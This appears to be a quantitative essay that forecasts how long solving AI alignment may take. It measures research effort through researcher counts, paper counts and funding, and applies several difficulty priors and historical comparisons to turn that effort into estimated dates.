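If grants grew steadily and recipients always spent them a year later, the delay would lower the estimate of current effort but not change its growth rate. When funding rises suddenly, however, a forecaster who dates effort by the announcement of grants also misjudges its growth, because they count trials that nobody has yet carried out. With a one-year delay, the $566 million from 2025 pays for research in 2026, and the much larger sum for 2026 mostly pays for work in 2027.

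Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money more than once when it passes through several of them. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, a longstanding funder of AI safety, is providing part of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme. Counting money only when it reaches a research group would avoid this, but that is rarely possible with the published figures.

### Converting dollars into researcher-years

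Rising salaries and computing costs make spending grow faster than research. To remove this effect, a forecaster can divide each year's spending by the full cost of employing one researcher for that year:

researcher-years = dollars spent / cost per researcher.

Suppose a funder spends $30 million in a year when a researcher costs $300,000. Three years later it spends $60 million, but a researcher now costs $450,000. Its spending has grown by 26% a year, but the number of researcher-years it pays for has grown by only 10% a year, from 100 to 133.

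The cost per researcher has to come from separate data. If a forecaster calculates it by dividing total spending by the number of researchers, dividing spending by that cost returns the original headcount. Economists usually use wages for this cost. Davidson's benchmark for ordinary growth in research effort, 4.3% a year in the United States from 1930 to 2014, comes from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

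Doing the same for alignment would require salary data for several years, which nobody seems to have collected. Job advertisements are one possible source. According to Manifund, the organization that runs SFF's grant rounds was offering engineers $250,000 to $350,000 in late 2026. That figure excludes overheads and covers only one kind of skilled labour in one year, so it can't show a trend.

Comparing grants with headcounts can still show how much faster funding has grown than the number of researchers. Interpolating between the headcounts for 2015, 2022 and 2025 gives about 1,550 technical researcher-years from 2017 to 2024, and about 540 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's $336 million comes to roughly $217,000 per researcher-year in the first period, and the $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025 comes to about $650,000. This threefold rise is far too large to come from salaries alone.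 It also includes money that recipients will spend later, money for security and field-building, and any increase in Coefficient's share of the field's funding.

A forecaster can convert funding to researcher-years by dividing it by the annual cost per researcher, counting either salaries alone or the full cost including computing. Using salaries alone counts money spent on chips as if it had hired more people. Using the full cost avoids this error but misses the extra experiments that each researcher can run with more computing power. The full cost is still the better choice, provided that the forecaster counts computing power as a separate input.

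### Growth rates compared

The measures give very different growth rates, and the fastest cannot describe the field's whole history. Silva's paper count grew 107% a year. If the number of researchers had grown that fast to reach 604 in 2025, there would have been less than one full-time researcher at the end of 2016, which is far too few. Paper counts are better evidence that many academics took up safety topics after 2022 than that total effort doubled every year.

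Headcount remains the best basis for a forecast despite its faults, because changes in publishing habits or prices don't affect its growth rate. Papers and grants suggest that effort has grown faster since 2022 than the long-run rate of 21%. How much faster is unclear, since nobody has separated new research from relabelled topics and unspent money. The growth rate for all thirteen funders is the least reliable in the table, because it compares actual grants with expected ones.

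| Measure | Latest yearly total | Growth a year | Doubling time | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers, long-run fit | 604 FTEs (2025) | 21% (2010–2025) | 3.6 years | Assumes constant staffing at each organization, which hides recent growth |
| Technical safety researchers, two estimates | 604 FTEs (2025) | 26% (2022–2025) | 3.0 years | The two lists cover different people |
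| Safety papers at ten conferences | 1,282 (2025) | 107% (2020–2025) | 11 months | Older topics move into the safety class |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 744 (2025) | 109% (2019–2025) | 11 months | Starts from only nine papers |
| Safety papers linked to known safety groups or funders | 150 (2026, without NeurIPS) | 63% (2019–2026) | 17 months | Starts from five papers; includes a move from forums to conferences |
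| All papers at five AI conferences | 12,026 (2024) | 26% (2014–2024) | 3.0 years | Covers all of AI, mostly unrelated to safety |
| All publications in information and computer science | 818,642 (2024) | 11.5% (2019–2024) | 6.4 years | Far wider than AI |
| Grants from SFF | $64 million (2026) | 25% (2023–2026) | 3.1 years | One new donor accounts for most of the growth |
| Grants from thirteen funders | $566 million (2025) | 227% (2025 to expected 2026) | 7 months | Compares past grants with plans that have a wider scope |

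## What the effort spent so far implies about difficulty

In an effort-weighted forecast, a problem's difficulty is the total effort needed to solve it. Nobody knows that total for alignment, so a forecaster needs a probability distribution over it and has to decide how far the roughly 3,170 researcher-years already spent without a solution should shift that distribution.

### A scale-free prior over difficulty

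Owen Cotton-Barratt described a simple model in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumed that every problem has a threshold, D, and that people solve the problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before then. He had in mind one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics or writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can say how hard these are even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but its cost is fairly easy to estimate.

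Someone with no idea of the scale of D should start from a scale-free prior, in which the density is a power of D. If z resources have failed to solve the problem, D must be larger than z. Removing the smaller values and rescaling the rest leaves a Pareto distribution:

chance that D exceeds x = (z/x)^α, for any x above z.

The exponent α sets the thickness of the tail and plays the same role as the number of virtual successes. Setting α = 1 therefore gives the time-invariant rule with effort in place of time, and the median further effort is 3,170 researcher-years. If α is 1/2, the median is about 9,500 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive α from first principles, but hopes that someone could estimate it from a very broad class of solved problems.

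He credits the Pareto model to Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, who justified it by dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's rule. They applied it to time, and to a slightly different event. MIRI's *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, explains that they were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still needed, which they compared to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off. A Pareto distribution suits forecasters who cannot tell how much work is left, but those with even a rough idea should use that instead.

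Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that the difficulty D lies between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and spreads belief evenly over log D between them. The chance of success before total effort reaches z is then log(z/x)/log(y/x). Every doubling of total effort within the limits adds the same chance of success, which is what he means by logarithmic returns. If effort z has not brought success, the chance that one more unit will is 1/(z · ln(y/z)), compared with α/z for the Pareto distribution. In both models, one more researcher-year has about half the chance of success in a field that has already put in twice as much effort.

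The upper limit has to be guessed, but it affects the results only through its logarithm. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt gives two examples, one with a 50% chance of a solution before total research reaches a thousand times its present level, and the other with a two-thirds chance before it reaches a hundred times its present level. The table compares these with the Pareto distribution. The results depend only on ratios of effort, so they would be the same whatever the present total is.

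| Belief after failure so far | Chance that the next doubling of total effort brings a solution | Chance of a solution before total effort reaches ten times its present level |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Pareto, α = 1/2 | 29% | 68% |
| Log-uniform, two-thirds chance by 100 times | 10% | 33% |
| Log-uniform, half chance by 1,000 times | 5% | 17% |

The first row puts 90% of the probability within a factor of ten of the effort already spent, which is surprisingly confident for someone who claims to know nothing. By Cotton-Barratt's test, someone who is ignorant of a problem's difficulty before work starts gives no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance of containing D. The one-virtual-success rule is convenient, but it isn't a neutral starting point for a forecast.

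He also lists cases where both models fail. One is a project that combines an unknown part with a long, predictable one. For example, if any solution to alignment would need at least 10,000 researcher-years of routine testing, 3,170 researcher-years without a solution are no evidence about the unknown part. Dividing the problem into smaller questions doesn't help much, because one of them may account for nearly all the difficulty.

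### Bad approaches and hard problems

A threshold model counts all researcher-years equally, whichever ideas the researchers worked on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026), which presents an economic model of how people search for solutions, drops this assumption. In the model, a solver thinks up approaches and works on them without knowing which are sound. Flawed approaches never succeed, while sound ones succeed at a random time that comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. A failure may therefore be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem.

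Let v be the chance that an approach is sound and λ the rate at which a sound approach succeeds. The chance that an approach fails through K units of effort is

S = 1 − v + v · e^(−λK).

If N approaches have each failed after K units of effort, the odds that the problem is hard rather than easy have risen by a factor of (S_hard/S_easy)^N. Here S_hard and S_easy are the probabilities that a single approach fails after K units of effort if the problem is hard and if it is easy. The formula assumes that the approaches fail independently.

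Wu illustrates the model with even odds of a hard problem, a 75% chance that each approach is sound, and success rates of 2 for an easy problem and 1/4 for a hard one. With those values, one unit of failed effort on a single approach raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 70%, and two units raise it to 73%. Further failure lowers it, to 65% after five units and 55% after ten. By that point the solver is fairly sure the approach is flawed, and failure on a flawed approach gives no evidence about how hard the problem is.

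How a field divides its effort can therefore matter more than the total. In the same example, eight units spent on one approach put the chance that the problem is hard at 58%, while eight units spread evenly over four approaches put it at 98%. A forecaster who knows only that 3,170 researcher-years have gone into alignment cannot tell which case applies. If most of that work went into variations on one idea, its failure is mainly evidence against that idea.

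Wu also shows that failure can be a reason to go back to old ideas. When a second approach fails, the solver becomes more inclined to think that the problem is hard, which partly explains why the first failed. The first approach is now more likely to be sound than it was when the solver dropped it, though success would probably take longer. The best strategy therefore alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile. Agent foundations, now a tiny share of safety papers, might deserve another look if newer methods keep failing. But we can't settle that case with Wu's model, because it assumes that all approaches look equally promising at first.

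### Steam engines, rockets and P versus NP

A forecaster who wants more than a prior from ignorance can compare alignment with other large problems. Dearnaley did so with a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial, through steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.)

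| Problem | Person-years | Period | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 | Reasonably safe by 1900 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 | Six Moon landings in seven attempts |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | Since 1971 | Unsolved |

These figures are rough estimates by a language model, Claude Opus, and nobody seems to have checked them against historical records. The steam estimate includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. But those numbers multiply to 22,500 to 67,500, so either there were far fewer inspectors for most of the period or the estimate is wrong. Boiler inspection is also a known, repeated task, which Cotton-Barratt excludes from his model because the effort it takes is predictable. Without the inspectors, the steam estimate falls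 to 5,000 to 10,000 person-years. Similarly, NASA and Apollo account for about 97% of the rocketry total, and much of that was engineering and construction.

Dearnaley estimated that alignment has had between about 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work, and looked at how far steam safety and rocketry had come after the same amount. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists had worked out the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75 to 88% of the work remained. By 27,000 person-years, the work was almost or completely finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945, when V-2 rockets could carry explosives 200 miles. It reached 27,000 around 1954, when the United States was considering ballistic missiles and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

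He thinks alignment has advanced less than steam safety had after comparable effort, but probably more than rocketry had. He concludes that alignment is harder than steam safety, probably easier than Apollo, and perhaps 10 to 20% done. He is optimistic partly because language models already understand human values fairly well and people can often read a model's reasoning as it works.

The percentage puts the total work between steam safety and Apollo only if we use his wide count of effort. If the 10,000 person-years in the middle of that range are 10 to 20% of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000, which is between the two. If the narrower count of 3,170 is 10 to 20% of the work, the total is about 16,000 to 32,000, almost the same as steam safety. To give a percentage at all, he must also estimate how much work is left. Anyone who trusts that estimate is like the person in Fallenstein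 and Mennen's example who already sees the plane taxiing, and has little use for a prior based on failure alone.

### How far the failures move the estimate

For a forecaster who does not trust the percentage, the comparisons can still set a prior. Let M be the median difficulty, judged before any work began: the amount of effort that would have had an even chance of producing a solution. With one virtual success, M takes the place of X − 1 in Davidson's formula, so after E researcher-years of failure,

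chance, judged beforehand, that they would all fail = M/(M + E)

median further effort = M + E.

If the forecaster takes M = 20,000, which is within the range for steam safety, the first 3,170 researcher-years had an 86% chance of failing, and the median further effort is now 23,170 researcher-years.

The median has risen even though a lot of work has been done, because the difficulty is uncertain and failure has ruled out the easiest possibilities, which gives the harder ones more weight. If the difficulty were known to be exactly 20,000, the remaining effort would be 16,830. Davidson illustrates the effect of failure with a traveller who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially gave rain a 1/2 chance each day, the median wait for rain rises from 1 day to 11. If the initial guess was 1/50, it rises from 49 days to 59. The wait lengthens by ten days in both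 cases, but this gives only the first traveller much reason to change plans.

| Prior median M | Chance that 3,170 researcher-years would fail | Median further effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace's rule, with the researcher-year as the trial) | 0.03% | 3,171 |
| 3,170 | 50% | 6,340 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 23,170 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 103,170 |
| 3.5 million | 99.9% | 3,503,170 |

When M is tiny, the estimate comes almost entirely from the failures, and the result is the Pareto distribution with α = 1. When M is large, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, so at M = 3.5 million, roughly the effort that went into rocketry, the failures raise the median by less than 0.1%.

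For the same reason, the failures so far are weak evidence about which comparison is better. Someone who began with even odds that M was 20,000 or 3.5 million would now give the larger figure a 54% chance. The two priors imply very different amounts of future work, but both made failure so far likely. Choosing between them would require evidence about how much progress the field has made.

Failure is also weak evidence that alignment is impossible. The Pareto distribution and the formula above assume that a solution exists, so a forecaster has to account separately for the possibility that none does. Someone who started with a 20% chance that alignment is impossible, and with M = 20,000 if it is possible, should now put the chance that it is impossible at about 22%. With M = 3,170, it would be 33%.

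Counting past effort more broadly makes the failures more informative. If the field has spent 27,000 person-years, Dearnaley's upper figure, then with M = 20,000 the chance that all of them would fail was only 43%, and the median further effort is 47,000 person-years. Failure at those odds is still not surprising. The broader count is arguably the fairer comparison, because Dearnaley used the same broad criteria for alignment and steam safety.

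### Work that misses the real problem

Some people think that aligning a superintelligent system needs a conceptual breakthrough, and that most current research contributes nothing to it. On this view, alignment is more like P versus NP than like steam safety. The relevant effort so far might be a tenth of the total, or 317 researcher-years. If a solution needs a median of 20,000 relevant researcher-years, there was a 98% chance that the first 317 would not produce one. The median further effort would be 20,317 relevant researcher-years, or about 203,000 researcher-years of alignment research of all kinds if the relevant share stayed at a tenth.

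But the discount for unhelpful work has to apply to both sides of the comparison. The person-years for steam safety presumably include work that led nowhere, so taking M from that total while discounting only alignment work would overestimate how much work is left. Under a scale-free prior, a constant share of unhelpful work cancels out, like any other fixed factor.

The objection is much stronger if the relevant share has been falling. Silva's count of agent foundations papers barely rose between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of safety papers multiplied. If the breakthrough had to come from agent foundations, the relevant effort hardly grew, and a calendar prior would describe those years better than one based on the whole field's headcount.

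Dearnaley doubts that a single breakthrough is missing. He says that outside specialized fields such as cryptography, safety usually comes from adding layers of precautions and patching faults until the result is good enough. He also argues that controlling a superintelligence need not depend on methods too clever for it to understand, since people can understand the simple drives that evolution gave them and still choose to follow them. He admits that this is far from a tested method and that he can't rule out the need for a new paradigm. Failures in alignment research are harder to interpret than failures to resolve P versus NP. Mathematicians have proved that three broad kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP, but alignment research has no equally clear record of which approaches cannot work.

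### Growth as evidence of progress

Under an effort-weighted prior, a field that has grown without finding a solution looks harder, all else equal, than one that stayed small. Yet people often join a field because its earlier work produced something, in which case the growth is a sign that the problem is tractable. In his analysis of research funding, Cotton-Barratt notes that work in an area can attract more resources by showing others that it is worthwhile, and that a field can lose funding as its best opportunities run out. For simplicity, his calculation assumes that other people's funding doesn't respond at all.

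The signal wouldn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a field like alignment was twice as likely to grow this fast if M was 20,000 as if M was 3.5 million. The 3,170 researcher-years of failure favour the larger figure by only 1.16 to 1, so starting from even odds, they lower the chance of the smaller figure to 46%. The growth then raises it to 63%, more than offsetting the failures.

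Growth may not deserve even that much weight. Half of alignment's researcher-years came after the spring of 2022, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and a large rise in funding. Many people may have joined because AI was becoming more powerful, which made the problem more urgent without making it easier. Rocketry also expanded enormously after 1958, which Dearnaley attributes to a political decision to demonstrate American supremacy in the Cold War. An observer could have inferred little from that growth about how close the programme was to reaching the Moon.

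A small field is equally ambiguous evidence of difficulty. P versus NP has had few person-years partly because few people are qualified to work on it, so the low total doesn't mean that mathematicians consider it hopeless. The research itself is better evidence of progress. For example, a forecaster can look at whether a method that works on today's models keeps working on stronger ones. A forecaster who uses that evidence should not also count the growth in the field that it caused, since that would count the same progress twice.

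### The bias in solved problems

We know the total effort that steam safety and the Moon landing took because people finished them. A prior based on finished projects leaves out abandoned and ongoing ones, so it probably makes M too low. P versus NP is on Dearnaley's list, but because it is unsolved, the effort so far gives only a lower limit. His guess at its full difficulty, 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, rests on what he calls a very arbitrary judgement of how much mathematicians have already done.

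Mathematics has better data on this bias, though in years rather than researcher-years. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) compares 60 solved problems with others that are still open. It plots their ages against an exponential curve with a rate of 2% a year, or a half-life of 35 years. But the simple model it uses to reproduce the data has an underlying rate of 1% a year, or a half-life of 69 years. A gap in that direction is expected, because a recently posed problem can appear among the solved ones only if someone solved it quickly.

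The standard remedy is to include the unsolved problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates a half-life of 117 years for conjectures taken from Wikipedia, using a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts an open conjecture as having lasted at least until now. Some bias remains, in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes conjectures look easier than they are. Especially hard conjectures may also become famous for being hard, which makes conjectures look harder.

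Davidson tried to correct for the same bias in technology. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. From these he derived an optimistic first-trial probability of 1/50 a year. His conservative probability, which tries to correct for the missing failures, is 1/300, making the median difficulty about six times higher. The size of the correction is his judgement, since nobody has a full list of the failures. A correction of the same size would raise the steam figure from 20,000 researcher-years to 120,000. The first 3,170 researcher-years would then have had a 97% chance of failing, and the median further effort would be about 123,000.

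## How the choice of trial changes the expected remaining time

Depending on what counts as a trial, 25 years without a solution to alignment can imply either a 19% or an 85% chance of finding one in the next ten years. Both figures assume 604 full-time researchers at the end of 2025, growth of 21% a year and about 3,170 researcher-years so far. They also assume that twice as many researchers make twice as many attempts, which may be too generous.

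### Four counts of the same failures

With a scale-free prior and one virtual success, the chance that a problem stays unsolved is the number of past trials divided by the total number of past and future trials. Sevilla and Erdil derived this rule for time, but it works for any quantity.

If each calendar year is a trial, there have been 25 trials so far, and there will be 35 by the end of 2035. The chance of a solution by then is 10/35, or 29%, and the median remaining time is 25 years.

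If each researcher-year is a trial and the field keeps growing by 21% a year, cumulative effort E also grows by 21% a year. The past total divided by the total t years from now is

chance of no solution in the next t years = E/(E · 1.21^t) = 1.21^(−t).

In ten years the total grows to 6.7 times its present size, so the chance of no solution is 1/6.7, or 15%, and the chance of a solution is 85%. The median remaining time is the time the total takes to double, which is ln 2/0.19, or 3.6 years.

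If the headcount stays at 604, doubling the total of 3,170 researcher-years takes 3,170/604, or 5.2 years. Ten years add 6,040 researcher-years, and the chance of a solution in that time is 6,040/9,210, or 66%.

Davidson considered using researcher-years as trials for AGI but preferred to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as a trial. This definition suits a problem whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because going from 100 researcher-years to 200 involves as many trials as going from 10,000 to 20,000. It also follows from a common economic model of research, if each 1% improvement in a technology has the same unknown chance of reaching the goal.

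If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, going from the first researcher-year to 3,170 took ln 3,170/ln 1.01, or 810 trials. If the total grows 21% a year, it adds about 19 trials a year. The median remaining time is the time another 810 trials would take, which is 42 years. Ten years would add 192 trials, so the chance of a solution in that time is 192/(810 + 192), or 19%.

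Davidson favours between half and one virtual success, so the table gives both.

| Trial | Median, one virtual success | Chance within ten years | Median, half a virtual success | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 25 years | 29% | 75 years | 15% |
| Researcher-year, growth continues | 3.6 years | 85% | 7.3 years | 61% |
| Researcher-year, headcount stays at 604 | 5.2 years | 66% | 16 years | 41% |
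| 1% increase in cumulative effort, growth continues | 42 years | 19% | 127 years | 10% |

### Why researcher-years give a short wait

Most of the increase from 29% to 85% comes from measuring past work by effort. If headcount stays fixed, every future year contains the same number of trials, as in the calendar count, but the chance still rises to 66% because all the work since 2001 amounts to only 5.2 years at the present level. Continued growth adds the other 19 percentage points. Expecting the field's growth to slow therefore doesn't justify returning to the calendar estimate. If growth falls to 10% a year from now on, the chance within ten years is 76%, and the median remaining time is 4.3 years.

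As long as the field keeps growing by 21% a year, the chance of a solution in the next year stays at 1 − 1/1.21, or 17%. Each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success per researcher-year, but the field adds enough researchers to offset this exactly. With calendar years as trials, the yearly chance falls from 3.8% now to 2.0% after another 25 years of failure.

Davidson rejects plain researcher-years partly because this 17% stays constant. If an exponentially growing field had failed for a thousand years, or a million, the rule would still give the same chance of success in the next year, which he finds unreasonable. A field can't grow by 21% a year for that long, but the problem already appears over the 25 years of alignment research. Someone who adopted the rule at the start of 2001, counting the 27 earlier researcher-years that the growth curve implies, would have put the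 chance of 25 more years without a solution at 0.9%.

### Percentage increases and the starting size

Counting percentage increases gives a longer expected wait than counting calendar years because cumulative effort used to grow much faster than its current 21% a year. It went from one researcher-year to 3,170 in about 25 years, an average of 38% a year. Those years contained about 32 trials each, while future years will contain 19 each at the current pace, so the past 25 years contained as many trials as the next 42 would. Percentage growth slows like this in any new field as the total gets larger. The second researcher-year doubled the total, while the 550 researcher-years of 2025 raised it by 21%.

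The answer also depends on where the count begins. Starting from ten researcher-years instead of one lowers the median to 30 years and raises the ten-year chance to 25%. Starting from 100 gives a median of 18 years and a ten-year chance of 36%. Each tenfold increase in the starting point lowers the median by 12 years. Starting from 27 researcher-years, the curve's total at the start of 2001, gives a median of 25 years, the same as when counting calendar years, because the total grew by a constant 21% a year from that point.

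No starting size is obviously right. Davidson faced a similar choice when he used computing power as the trial, and he started from the amount one dollar would have bought in 1956. For alignment, a forecaster could start from the first year of work by one person, or from the point at which the field had enough people to make a serious attempt. These two starting sizes can easily differ by a factor of ten.

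A forecast based on percentage increases also depends much more on continued growth. If the headcount stays at 604, the chance of a solution within ten years is 12%, but the median remaining time is about 16,600 years, because total effort would have to multiply by 3,170 again without any new researchers. Davidson calculated a similar case for AGI, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years. If the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, there would be a 41% chance that AGI took more than 1.2 million years.

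### Adjusting for unusually fast growth

Davidson's lower first-trial probabilities avoid the optimism of the scale-free priors. But he chose them for calendar years by looking at research fields that were themselves growing, so counting all of alignment's growth would count some of it twice.

His solution is to count only unusual growth. He assumes that the calendar forecast already reflects growth of 4.3% a year, his benchmark for ordinary research. He then sets the chance of success for each 1% increase so that a field growing at 4.3% gets the same forecast as before and a faster-growing field gets a higher one.

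Alignment has grown by 21% a year, so each of its calendar years counts as ln 1.21/ln 1.043, or 4.5, typical years. The 25 years of failure become 113 typical years, and the next ten become 45. If the first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/X, then

chance of no solution in the next ten years = (X − 1 + 113)/(X − 1 + 158).

At X = 300 this is 412/457, which makes the chance of a solution 9.9%, compared with 3.0% when every calendar year counts equally.

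| First-trial probability | Within ten years, calendar | Within ten years, adjusted | Median, calendar | Median, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 28% | 28% | 26 years | 25 years |
| 1/100 | 7.5% | 17.6% | 124 years | 47 years |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 9.9% | 324 years | 91 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1,024 years | 246 years |

Fast growth in research effort means more trials in the next ten years, but also more failures so far. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of success per trial depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so the two effects cancel. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the failures hardly change the estimate, and the ten-year chance of success rises about fourfold, close to the maximum increase of 4.5 times.

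The adjusted figures depend on the growth rate assumed to be typical. Davidson also tries 8.6%, the high end for individual research fields. With that value, the ten-year chance for alignment is 6.1% at a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 12.8% at 1/100. The adjustment also assumes that cumulative effort always grew at 21%. If we instead count from the first researcher-year and return typical growth to 4.3%, the 113 typical years of failure become 191, and the ten-year chances are 8.5% and 13.5% for the same two first-trial probabilities.

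None of these choices brings the result close to 85%. A forecaster who initially expected the problem to take a typical field a century or more can fully account for alignment's rapid growth and still think a solution in the next ten years is unlikely.

### From difficulty to dates

A forecaster who has estimated the difficulty in researcher-years can turn it into a date directly. Let F be the further effort that the problem needs. Then

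years with growth = ln(1 + F/E)/g

years without growth = F/604.

In the steam-engine comparison, the median further effort is 23,170 researcher-years. That work takes 11 years if annual effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.19 per year, and 38 years without growth. The 11-year figure is ln(1 + 23,170/E)/0.19, where 23,170/E is 7.3.

| Median difficulty judged beforehand | Median further effort | Years with growth | Researchers by then | Years without growth | Chance within ten years, with growth |
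|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,170 | 6,340 | 5.8 | 1,800 | 10 | 74% |
| 20,000 (steam-engine safety) | 23,170 | 11 | 5,000 | 38 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 103,170 | 18 | 20,000 | 171 | 15% |
| 3.5 million (rocketry) | 3,503,170 | 37 | 670,000 | 5,800 | 0.5% |

If alignment is as hard as rocketry, it needs about 150 times as much further work as if it is as hard as steam-engine safety. But if the field grows 21% a year, the solution comes only 26 years later. A tenfold increase in the remaining work adds about 12 years, because the field does most of the extra work at the end, when it is largest.

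The same compression makes each forecast suspiciously precise. Suppose someone in 2001 had put the median difficulty at 20,000 and had known that the field would grow by 21% a year. They would have put half their probability between 2030 and 2041. With a median of 3.5 million, they would have put half in an equally long period centred on 2062. Davidson objects to this too, because someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is has no good reason to think it much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

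The later dates also require growth that can't last. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off eventually. His sources include a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 and a 2017 study by the Chinese company Tencent that estimated there were 200,000 AI researchers worldwide. If it grew 21% a year, alignment alone would have 22,400 researchers by about 2044, 200,000 by about 2056, and eight billion, the current world population, in 86 years.

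If growth instead stops after ten years, the field levels off at about 4,060 people. A problem that needs 23,170 more researcher-years still takes 11 years, because the field does most of the work before growth stops. One that needs 3.5 million researcher-years takes about 870 years instead of 37. For a problem as hard as rocketry, the solution date depends mostly on how long the field keeps growing.

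### When an undercount matters

If the count of 604 has always missed one researcher for every two it included, the true total so far is about 4,750 researcher-years, and the next ten years contain about 27,200 instead of 18,150. Both the past and future totals are larger by the same factor. Under a scale-free prior, the forecast depends only on the ratio between them, so the median remains 3.6 years and the ten-year chance remains 85%.

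Undercounting the field changes the forecast if the forecaster has stated the difficulty as a fixed number of researcher-years. With a median difficulty of 20,000 researcher-years and a growing field, using the larger field size raises the chance of a solution within ten years from 44% to 52% and lowers the median remaining time from 11.1 years to 9.6. Without growth, the median falls from 38 years to 27. If the true field is three times as large as the count, the median is 7.4 years with growth and 16 without.

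Undercounting research effort doesn't change the expected remaining time if the difficulty estimate leaves out the same kinds of work. The total for steam-engine safety used broader criteria than the alignment count of 604, so comparing the two probably overstates the expected remaining time.

Counting percentage increases as trials is an intermediate case. If the true total is 1.5 times as large but the count still starts from one researcher-year, there are more past increases, and the median rises from 42 years to 44. It stays at 42 only if the starting size rises by the same factor.

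An undercount that changes over time is more serious, because it distorts the growth rate. For example, including the post-training teams at AI companies raises the estimated growth in research effort over the last decade to 43% a year. Under a scale-free prior, the median remaining time then falls to 1.9 years, and the chance that it is under ten years rises to 97%.

### The same forecast with papers and dollars

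If research effort keeps growing at its past rate, the median remaining time under the scale-free prior is the doubling time of that effort. Papers and dollars have grown much faster than headcount, so using them as trials gives an even shorter median.

The growth rate depends on which papers count. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), defines AI safety very broadly, including security and related concerns. It used a machine-learning model to sort the articles, with some false positives, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, far slower than the 109% a year for safety papers at three leading conferences. ETO's total is also many times larger, but its size makes no difference under a scale-free prior.

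If each dollar counts as a trial, the largest funder's figures give one of the fastest growth rates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. They grew by 109%, which is coincidentally the same rate as for the conference papers.

| Trial | Growth a year | Median remaining time | Chance within ten years |
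|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-year, typical research field | 4.3% | 16 years | 34% |
| Researcher-year, long-run fit | 21% | 3.6 years | 85% |
| Researcher-year, from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 | 35% | 2.3 years | 95% |
| Paper, ETO's broad definition | 33% | 2.4 years | 94% |
| Paper, three conferences | 109% | 11 months | 99.9% |
| Dollar granted by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 25% | 3.1 years | 89% |
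| Dollar committed by Coefficient Giving | 109% | 11 months | 99.9% |

A 99.9% chance that comes from a growth rate alone is not credible. The forecast that counts papers has also failed a small test. The three conferences published 1,329 safety papers from 2019 to 2025, and two of them had already added 999 in 2026. With one virtual success, the rule gave those 999 papers a 999/2,328, or 43%, chance of containing the solution. Their failure to contain it is weak evidence against the rule, but it is hard to believe that anyone who had read the earlier papers would have thought 43% was reasonable.

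The dollar figures are no better a guide to research effort. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its commitments reach the expected $1 billion for 2026 and keep growing at that rate, the median remaining time falls to about eight months, close to the seven months implied by Manifund's totals for thirteen funders.

Some of this money will hire more researchers, but Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries.

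### What the 85% means

If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, 85% of the researcher-years spent on alignment by the end of 2035 will date from 2026 or later. Under the rule, that share is also the chance of a solution by then, regardless of whether any current method works.

The figure is a reason not to treat the calendar forecast as a cautious default. Under that forecast, a researcher-year in 2001 was almost a hundred times as likely to bring a solution as one in 2025. Someone with no view on how much research the problem needs should therefore expect a solution sooner than the forecast implies.

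But at the end of 2015, a forecaster who used the rule and expected growth of 21% would have given alignment the same 85% chance of being solved by the end of 2025. The calendar prior would have given 40%. No solution came, and the calendar prior would have given that outcome about four times the probability that the rule did.

Davidson argues that a forecaster who is unsure which trial to use should spread their belief over several and shift it towards those under which the observed failures were more likely. He illustrates this with a button that has an even chance of being one that makes a popping sound on half of all presses or one that never does. Someone who never changes those odds gives each press a 25% chance of a pop and three presses a 58% chance of at least one, which is higher than the 50% chance they give to the button being able to pop at all.

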